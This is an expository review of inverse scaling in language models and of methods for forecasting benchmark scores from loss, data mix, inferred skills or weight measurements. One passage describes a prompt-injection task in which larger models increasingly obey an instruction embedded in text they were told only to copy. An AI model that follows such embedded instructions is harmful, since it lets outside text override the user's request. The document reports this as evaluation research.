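McKenzie and colleagues define a larger model as one trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more text. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic families, the amount of text hardly changed with size, so the models within each family differ mainly in parameter count. We can't tell from the contest how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for examples of it.

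### Judging a bet by its outcome

In hindsight neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Suppose a player takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. The average result is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 20 = −$88, so the player should have refused, even if they win the $20.

The prompt gives several solved examples before the question. Their answers are all correct, but in each one a good bet wins or a bad bet loses, so two rules fit the examples. One is to work out the bet's average result, and the other is to check whether the player won, which needs no arithmetic. The two rules give opposite answers to the final question.

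Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the task on four sizes of Google's PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 46.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.0%, the 62-billion-parameter model 44.8% and the 540-billion-parameter model 88.3%. A model that always judged by the outcome would score zero, so the 8-billion-parameter model probably did worse than the smallest one because it had learned that rule from the examples and used it most of the time.

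### Four proposed causes

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by what they think causes the decline:

- **Strong priors.** The model repeats something it memorised in training instead of following the prompt. In Memo Trap, it has to end a famous saying with a different word.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The training text contains human mistakes, and a better predictor of text reproduces them better.
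- **Distractor tasks.** The question resembles an easier one, and the model answers that one instead.
- **Misleading examples.** The solved examples are correct but also fit a wrong rule, as in hindsight neglect.

The table gives the PaLM results for all 11 tasks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

| Task | Proposed cause | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
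|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Modus Tollens | Imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NeQA | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
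| Sig Figs | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

### Declines that reverse

The largest PaLM model used about 4.5 times the training compute of Chinchilla, which had used the most of any model in the contest. With PaLM's results included, Wei and colleagues classify only four tasks as still getting worse with size. Six others are U-shaped, with scores that fall and then rise again, and Repetitive Algebra improves throughout.

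Performance recovers on the six U-shaped tasks, but the largest model beats the smallest on only two of them, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. Three of the U shapes also depend on just one of the four model sizes, because performance on Memo Trap, NeQA and Sig Figs recovers only at 540 billion parameters. Classifying the tasks involves some judgement too. Performance on Prompt Injection improved between 62 and 540 billion parameters, yet the paper lists the task as inverse scaling.

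A decline or recovery in smaller models therefore does not reliably predict how still larger ones will perform. McKenzie and colleagues could test GPT-4 on five of the tasks. It did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM had not recovered, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. In Prompt Injection, the prompt tells the model to copy or capitalise a sentence and to ignore any instruction inside it. In most model families, the loss fell until about 10²¹ operations of training compute, as models learned to copy, and then rose as they began to follow the inserted instruction.

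### Learning half of a task

The distractor explanation can account for a U shape with very little machinery. NeQA consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" added, such as one asking what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Let q be the chance that a model knows the answer to the plain question, and n the chance that it takes account of "not". If it knows the answer, it is right only when it also notices the negation. If it doesn't know the answer, it guesses. Its expected score is

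q × n + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + q × (n − 1/2)

As long as n is below one half, extra knowledge pushes the score further below chance. Once n passes one half, the same knowledge helps. With made-up values:

| Model | Knows the plain answer | Notices "not" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 88% |

This also removes most of the conflict with the quantization model. The medium model has more skills than the small one, but it has only one of the two skills the task needs. Its average loss still improves, because questions without an added "not" are far more common in text. By this formula, PaLM's score of 40.0% at 540 billion parameters means it accounted for the negation at most 40% of the time.

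Wei and colleagues propose the distractor explanation for all the contest's tasks, but they call it speculative and don't test it. One could test it by measuring performance on the plain and negated questions separately at each model size. They note that this test would be imperfect because doing the easier task may be a step towards the harder one as well as a distraction from it.

There is even less evidence about the role of model components. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model sees a sequence that alternates between two symbols and has to break the pattern at the end. McKenzie and colleagues relate the failure to induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. This is plausible, but the contest involved no ablations, and PaLM's accuracy falls only from 4.8% to almost zero as the model gets larger.

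### When the prompt contradicts what a model has learned

A strong prior can make larger models do worse only if the influence of memory grows faster with size than the influence of the prompt. There is some indirect evidence that it does. Larger models memorise rarer sequences, and Jin and colleagues found that pruning weights damages recall much sooner than it damages reading an answer from a passage. A small model may follow the prompt partly because it has memorised less that conflicts with it.

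One could test this directly by counting how often each saying in Memo Trap occurs in the training text and checking whether performance declines more steeply on the common ones, or by removing some sayings and retraining. McKenzie and colleagues did neither. They note that nearly all model families show the same trend, so it doesn't depend on one training collection, but famous sayings are probably common in all such collections.

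Other work seems to show the opposite, that larger models are better at setting aside what they know. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers gave models classification examples with swapped labels, so that a favourable film review might be labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. Small models lost only a little accuracy, because they kept to the usual meaning of the labels. The accuracy of large models fell well below 50%, which means they had adopted the swapped labels. But GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing.

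The large models did worse when scored against the true labels. But a user who gives a model twenty consistent examples of an unusual rule probably wants the model to follow it, and the large models followed it better. Whether this is inverse scaling therefore depends on which answers the tester treats as correct.

The two results are compatible if size strengthens both influences. Let e be the evidence from the prompt and m the influence of memory, both in log-odds, so that the model follows the prompt with probability σ(e − m). To use invented numbers, a small model with an e of 1.5 and an m of 1 follows the prompt 62% of the time, while a larger model with an e of 2 and an m of 3 follows it 27% of the time. Several examples in the prompt might raise the larger model's e to 5, and it would then follow the prompt 88% of the time. The PaLM results fit this pattern. A single solved example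 raised the 540-billion-parameter model's score from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine, where the prompt gives a symbol such as π a new value, and from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap.

Training data also changes the balance, so size alone doesn't determine which influence is stronger. Instruction tuning, further training on following written requests, made models worse at adopting swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the natural labels, so that a model can't rely on what the labels mean. Symbol tuning restored much of the ability at every model size tested, although its training data contained no swapped labels.

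In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models were shown examples with swapped labels, and about half of their predictions then matched those labels (51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another). The examples had weakened the models' usual reading of the labels without replacing it, much as in GPT-3. The paper concludes that small models cannot learn swapped labels, and it reports a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one, which always differ, so it would be zero for any model.

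Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theoretical reason for the effect of size. They worked out the best solutions for two simplified transformers and found that small models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while large models cover more features and are therefore more sensitive to noise in the prompt's examples. This resembles the ranking of features by utility in Huang and colleagues' linear networks. The theory covers only simplified models, and the experiments on real ones are preliminary.

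### Heads that copy false examples

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most specific evidence about components. The researchers gave models solved examples with either correct or incorrect answers, and extracted a prediction after each layer. Predictions were similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers. After a certain layer they diverged, and accuracy with incorrect examples kept falling through the later layers. The researchers traced part of this fall to attention heads in late layers that attend to earlier examples and copy their false answers. Ablating these "false induction heads" reduced the loss of accuracy.

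The ablations are good evidence that these heads contribute to errors in the models that have them, but they don't explain why performance declines with size. To explain that, the heads would have to get stronger as models grow, in step with the errors, and removing them would have to raise the large model's score to the small one's. The examples in those experiments also contained wrong answers, whereas the examples in hindsight neglect are correct and only suggest a wrong rule. A head that copies answers might still contribute to errors in Repetitive Algebra. In that task, many of the solved examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different one, and Wei and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat the last example's answer.

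### Imitating people, and failing to

The contest has one task for unwanted imitation, called Modus Tollens. The model reads an argument such as "If John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet" and must say whether the conclusion is correct. People often get such arguments wrong, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learned the mistake from that text.

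Nobody in the contest looked for those examples, and the results may have a simpler explanation. The right answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes", so a model that always answers "Yes" scores 100%, and one that slightly favours "No" on every question scores 0%. PaLM went from 100% at 1 billion parameters to 0% at 8 billion, which looks more like a change of preferred answer than the loss of a logical skill. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. Adding invalid arguments, for which the right answer is "No", would show whether the small models could distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Influence functions might then help find training documents that contribute to the mistake.

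Sometimes a larger model does worse at a task because its predictions have become less like people's. Psychologists use language models to estimate how surprising each word in a text is, since readers tend to slow down at unexpected words. This measure, called surprisal, is the word's negative log probability, which also defines the model's loss. Among recent transformers, larger models predict words better, but their surprisal matches reading times less well.

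*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data Amount, and Surprisal's Fit to Reading Times* (Oh and colleagues, 2024) traced this decline to rare words. Across four model families and four collections of reading data, the effect of size was strongest on the least frequent words, which larger models predicted too easily to match human reading times. Versions saved during training showed that models learn rare words late and that larger models learn them more accurately. The advantage of size on rare items therefore also makes larger models' predictions less like a human reader's. A reader who has met a technical term twice pauses over it, while a large model may have learned exactly when to expect it. Of the declines in this section, this one has the best evidence from data, and it involves no loss of ability to predict text.

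### Large models that answer at too much length

A model can also fail to express an ability it has. The simplest way to check for this is to change the prompt while keeping the same weights. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example with written reasoning to Modus Tollens, every PaLM model scored above 99%. On NeQA, the largest model's score rose from 40.0% to 89.0%. But written steps also give a model more computation, so a higher score doesn't prove that it could have answered directly. Written steps don't always help, either. On Sig Figs, which tests rounding to a given number of significant figures, the largest model scored 72.8% with an example that gave only the answer and 32.5% with one that included reasoning.

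In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that large models often fail on ordinary test questions because they write too much. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more by over five percentage points. The small models averaged 66.1% on these problems, and the large ones averaged 41.5%.

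Hakim then gave the 115 problems to seven models with instructions to be brief, for example to solve a maths problem in under 50 words.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt shortened the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78. The large models then overtook the small ones on the chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from the science subjects of MMLU.

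The study selected problems because large models had failed and small ones had succeeded, which is a serious difficulty because some of those results were luck. The text refers to 11 large models, but the list of models contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all of them Llamas, and 19 small ones. Suppose that every small model had an 80% chance of solving any problem and every large one 90%, with independent errors. Large models would then be more likely to solve every problem, yet the small models would still score more than five points higher on roughly one problem in six. Real errors are not independent, so this isn't an estimate of how many of the 115 are due to chance, but it does show that 7.7% is not surprising by itself.

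Selection also affects the second experiment. Almost any change of prompt alters which problems a model gets wrong. These problems were chosen because the large models failed them, so after such a change the large models' scores would tend to rise and the small models' scores would tend to fall, as both did. A fairer test would choose the problems using one set of models, measure the effect of brevity on others, and include a reworded prompt that did not ask for short answers. Hakim acknowledges that the large models in the experiment were partly chosen for their tendency to write too much, which makes the 67% reduction in the gap an upper limit.

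The brief prompt also changed the instructions about answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the usual prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. The scoring software marked an answer wrong if it could not find a choice in it. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, the gap between small and large models was 71.4 points with the usual prompt and 18.8 with the brief one. A 71.4-point gap on easy questions suggests that many answers were marked wrong because of their format. In a manual check of 200 random responses, the software had read 98.5% correctly, but a 1.5% error rate across all 46,035 responses would mean about 690 misread responses, more than the 460 that the four largest models gave to the chosen problems.

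The maths problems are a cleaner comparison, because both prompts left the format of the answer open. Small models led by 13.1 points with the first prompt and large models led by 7.7 with the second, but there were only 13 problems. On BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, brevity made no useful difference. The experiment shows that large models could answer many of the questions they had failed, so the first prompt had understated their ability. It is much weaker evidence that the length of their answers had caused the failures. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied a different kind of scaling, in which the same model becomes less accurate on some tasks as it writes longer reasoning before answering.

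### Smaller vision-language models that beat larger ones

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, also searched ordinary tests for inverse scaling, but they report how many comparisons they made. Their study covers 19 open models that answer questions about images, drawn from four families and ranging from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. For each pair of models in a family and each category of question, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. They recorded a case of inverse scaling when the difference was at least five and the category had at least 20 questions.

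They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three quarters of all comparisons. In 133 of the cases, the difference would have been statistically significant at the 5% level if that comparison had been the only one tested. They describe these figures as exploratory because they chose the cases from the same data and the comparisons overlap.

The strongest cases are too large to be luck. In one category, Jigsaw, models choose the piece that completes a picture. On 45 of its 150 questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was right and one with 30 billion, of which only 3 billion are active for each token, was wrong. The reverse happened on nine. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven in the smaller one's favour would be about one in 2.7 million, so it would be unlikely even among 10,434 comparisons.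 The dense Qwen model with 32 billion parameters also scored 22 percentage points lower than the 4-billion-parameter model. Thirteen categories showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, and one, which requires reasoning across several views of a scene, did so in all four.

The declines rarely continue across the whole range of sizes. The smallest model in a family beat the largest by five or more questions in only nine of 666 comparisons. Scores often rise and fall between those two sizes. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight InternVL models scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%, from smallest to largest. There were only 29 such questions, so one answer changes a score by more than three percentage points.

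Saxena and colleagues tested whether the larger models did worse only because they answered without enough reasoning. When both models in each case were asked to reason step by step, the smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to zero. The larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, while the smaller one kept a lead of at least five questions in 96. Some of this shrinkage is expected because the cases were chosen for the size of the smaller model's lead, and in 251 cases the smaller model lost accuracy. But if the original leads were due to luck alone, far fewer than a quarter should have persisted under a new prompt.

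About 42% of the cases in BLINK, a test of visual perception that includes the jigsaws, persisted, compared with under 8% in the main set of university-level questions, perhaps because reasoning can recover knowledge that a model failed to use but can't make up for poor information about the image. Some of the failures were also due to flawed questions. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 127 questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly and judged 15.7% of them to be ambiguous or wrongly labeled.

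Saxena and colleagues warn that even the persistent cases can't be attributed to parameter count alone, because models sold under one family name can also differ in their language model, image-processing component, training data and later tuning. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model may do worse at jigsaws because its developer prepared the images differently. They suggest training models of several sizes with one fully published recipe to isolate the effect of size. Until then, the paper's results are more useful for choosing among existing models than for explaining what extra parameters do.

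## Predicting task scores from component measurements

If a measurement more detailed than average loss captures why some tasks improve and others decline, it should also predict a new model's scores more accurately. Researchers have tried to predict scores from losses on individual tokens, descriptions of training data and model design, skills inferred from many tests, and measurements of a model's weights and internal vectors.

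### Forecasting the rest of a training run

The usual forecast uses a logistic law, an S-shaped curve that converts average loss L into accuracy on one task:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Researchers fit b, a, k and M separately for each task. The curve can only move in one direction, so it can't describe a score that falls and then recovers.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with NeuNeu, a neural network of 19.5 million parameters that learns from earlier training runs how accuracy tends to develop. A forecast takes three steps:

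1. During the first 20% of a training run, researchers test the model at intervals and record its accuracy on the task and the compute spent between tests.
2. They also record the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of web text, without averaging.
3. NeuNeu compresses these probabilities into one vector, combines it with the accuracy history, and predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point. The middle of the range is the main forecast.

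The team trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks. They tested it on runs with a new random seed or a new dataset, on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that is not a pure transformer. NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for logistic laws.

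Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the model's true average loss at the later point, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. But only NeuNeu was given the model's accuracy during the first fifth of training, and that mattered more. A version of NeuNeu that used accuracy histories and no losses achieved about 90% of the improvement. The token probabilities accounted for the other 10%, or roughly 0.16 percentage points.

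The table gives the average error on six of the tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Logistic law | Accuracy history only | History and average probability | History and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.01 | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 2.61 | 1.38 | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.96 | 2.18 | 3.62 | 1.91 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.68 | 3.22 | 4.63 | 2.59 |
| MMLU | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
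| BoolQ | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.42 | 5.28 |

Token probabilities nearly halved the error on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but made little difference on MMLU. Hu and colleagues conclude that averaging discards useful information. But the fourth column shows that adding the average probability made most forecasts worse than using accuracy history alone. Extra information can't hurt an ideal predictor, so the version given the average probably learned to use it in a way that didn't carry over to new models. The two versions also process the probabilities differently, so averaging may not be the only reason their errors differ.

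NeuNeu doesn't show why a score will rise. It receives no task label, and its training used random stretches of the web text, so it can't easily have learned which tokens exercise the skill a test requires. It may rely on the overall shape of the loss distribution, such as whether a few tokens account for most of the loss. Hu and colleagues suggest that studying what the network extracts could lead to better formulas. Its forecasts also start only a fifth of the way through training, so they can help a developer decide whether to finish a run but can't be used for a model that is still being planned.

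### Adding data and design to size

A developer knows a planned model's training mixture and design. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) asked whether adding this information improves predictions made from size and token count alone. They collected 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. For each model, they recorded details of the architecture and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in the training data.

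Many developers don't publish how much of each type of text is in their training data, so the team had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted them by type. Where they could check the method, the share of web-like text a model generated correlated at 0.92 with the share of web text in its training data.

The extra features reduced the prediction error on all 12 benchmarks, by between 3% and 28%. The largest improvement was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it fell from 8.1 to 6.9, and on MMLU with five solved examples it fell from 4.0 to 3.5. Some of this improvement may come from feature selection, because the researchers kept the features that most reduced the prediction error on these same models.

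The share of code in the training data was one of the most informative additions. Models trained on more code did better on HumanEval but worse on several tests of ordinary language, and a share of 15% to 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Design choices unrelated to size, such as how a model represents token positions, had small effects.

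These correlations come from comparing finished models. Models in one family usually share a training mixture, so the proportion of code in it can stand in for the family and its developer's other choices. If developers who use more code also filter their text more carefully, an effect the predictor attributes to code may come from the filtering.

Liu and colleagues tested two of the patterns directly by training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. About 8% code worked best for language tests alone, and 15% to 25% for language and code tests together, as the analysis had predicted. More web text mostly hurt performance on TruthfulQA, although the loss was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%. These experiments are better evidence that the mixture causes the differences, but they used only one model size, so they can't show whether the mixture changes how much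 a larger model gains.

The predictor is also unsuitable for forecasting larger models because it uses decision trees, which sort models into groups and assign each group a fixed value. A model ten times larger than any in the collection would therefore get the same forecast as the collection's largest model if their other features matched. Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to predict within the range they studied, which included few models above 50 billion parameters.

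### Inferring a few skills from many tests

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few underlying quantities might predict many scores. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such quantities in the scores of 77 models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination was roughly an average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and the researchers called them general, reasoning and programming capability.

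Within a family, each capability S rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute C. The score on a new task then depends on a weighted sum of the capabilities:

S = θ log C + ν

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here θ and ν depend on the model family, while the β values and α depend on the task. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second formula to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of stronger ones on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024, and in September it checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that they still worked. This is a stronger test than most in this literature, but the method predicts one test score from others, so it can only be used after the new model has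 been trained and tested.

Sloth, short for "skills scaling laws", removes that requirement. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, express each skill in terms of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N log D

Only α differs between model families, so researchers can estimate it from one small model and predict the scores of a larger model in the same family. The team left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models out of the fit and predicted their HumanEval scores with what it calls decent accuracy.

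Sharing the β values between families makes the method practical, but it assumes that training data raises or lowers a skill by the same amount at every size. The biography experiments by Gu and colleagues contradict this assumption, because the share of biographies in the training data determined the size at which models began to learn them. Sloth may therefore work best for families with similar training mixtures.

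The most accurate version of Sloth for the combined set of tests had three skills, which Maia Polo and colleagues named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following after looking at which tests depended on each one. Reasoning improved mainly with model size, and knowledge with both size and data. "Knowledge" here refers mostly to ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test school science and common sense. Roberts and colleagues tested factual recall instead, so their finding that knowledge questions benefit more from larger models, and code from more data, does not necessarily conflict with Sloth's results.

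The scores alone can't determine what the skills are. If Λ is the table of how strongly each test depends on each skill, and θ now stands for a model's list of skills, the predictions depend only on the product Λθ. For any invertible matrix R,

Λθ = (ΛR)(R⁻¹θ)

so a different set of skills, each a mixture of the original ones, predicts exactly the same scores. Maia Polo and colleagues chose the set that was easiest to interpret. The choice of how many skills to fit matters too. With two skills, instruction following merged with the others, and with four the interpretation no longer held.

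There is no good evidence that these skills correspond to components. The skills describe how models differ, so two abilities with separate circuits would appear as one skill if developers always improved both together. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It inferred two kinds of difficulty in planning tasks and predicted them from the models' internal vectors. The mean squared error was 3.29 for a model with 9 billion parameters and 2.72 for one with 27 billion, compared with 3.81 for a prediction from surface properties of the problems. After adjusting for those properties, the errors were 3.37 and 3.60, so the larger model's advantage disappeared. The experiment also concerns what makes a task hard, which a model can represent without having a separate component for each skill.

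### Forecasts from inside the model

No published study appears to have measured a circuit or feature in small models and used it to forecast a larger model's test score before the larger model was trained. Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms in Pythia models of different sizes, which gives some reason to think such forecasts could work.

The closest attempt fine-tunes small models instead of measuring their parts. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started with models that scored no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them on it. After fine-tuning, the ability appeared in less capable models. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data, fitted a formula for this shift, and used it to estimate when models without fine-tuning would acquire the ability. On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, they could in some cases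 predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is only about twice the model size under compute-optimal training. The method doesn't identify what the larger model acquires.

Other researchers have looked for signs of quality in the weights. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, used only the final layer, whose weights form a matrix W. The eigenvalues of WᵀW describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. With the best choice of its one free setting, their measure is a constant plus

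½ ln(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

The logarithm is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become more uneven. The measure correlated with test accuracy among Pythia models and among Qwen3.5 models. Computing it requires no training or test data.

However, larger models in a family usually have both higher scores and a wider final layer, so the correlation doesn't show that the measure predicts scores better than parameter count alone. The theory behind the measure also assumes that a model fits its training data exactly, which large language models don't. Wilson and colleagues took their measurements during or after training, so they did not predict a model's scores before its training began.

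Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, dispute the value of such measures altogether. They focused on an older measure, an exponent that describes how the eigenvalues are distributed and supposedly lies between 2 and 6 in well-trained layers. In small image classifiers, they replaced one layer's trained weights with its starting weights or with new random ones. For some layers, accuracy hardly changed even though the exponent moved far outside that range. In other cases, accuracy collapsed while the exponent stayed within it. They report similar failures in larger models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-1B.

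These experiments are good evidence that the exponent doesn't cause or explain good performance. They are weaker evidence against using it as a predictor, because a measure could fail on models with one randomised layer, which ordinary training doesn't produce, and still rank normal models correctly. Mason-Williams and colleagues also prove that multiplying the weights in one layer and dividing those in the next by the same number can give several related measures almost any value without changing what the network computes. This proof doesn't apply to the ratio of means above, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by a constant doesn't change that ratio.

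Measurements of internal vectors, like those of weights, require a model that has already been trained. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, correlates with how a model's vectors are spread over the available dimensions. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses internal vectors to choose a small set of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark.

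Predicting a task score from a circuit would take two extrapolations, one for how strong the circuit will be in the larger model and another for how the score depends on that strength. Researchers would also have to know which circuit to measure in small models that still fail the task. Lieberum and colleagues, for example, found the attention heads that choose a multiple-choice letter by studying the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which could already answer multiple-choice questions.

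### What outsiders can test on closed models

Developers of closed models generally publish neither the parameter count nor the training data, and users can't inspect the weights. This rules out most of the methods for outsiders:

| Method | Information needed | Possible for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws | Scores on standard tests | Yes, to predict one score from others |
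| Sloth | Scores, parameters and training tokens | No |
| Not-Just-Scaling Laws | Parameters, training tokens, design and data | No |
| NeuNeu | Scores and token probabilities from early in training | No |
| Weight measures | Final-layer weights | No |
| Circuit measurements | Weights and internal vectors | No |

In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the first method on closed models to predict GPT-4's performance on tests of multi-step computer tasks from the scores of weaker models. They could not relate that performance to GPT-4's training compute because OpenAI had not disclosed the figure. Estimates of model size from factual recall are too imprecise to substitute for it.

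Results from open models may not carry over to the closed models of 2026 either. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on models with at most 12 billion parameters and, like Liu and colleagues, studied only pretraining. Developers now train their models much further after pretraining, which can change test scores without changing the parameter count. A developer could run all of these tests on its own models, including the missing forecast from a circuit. Outsiders could check the result only if the developer published the prediction before training and released the measurements afterwards.
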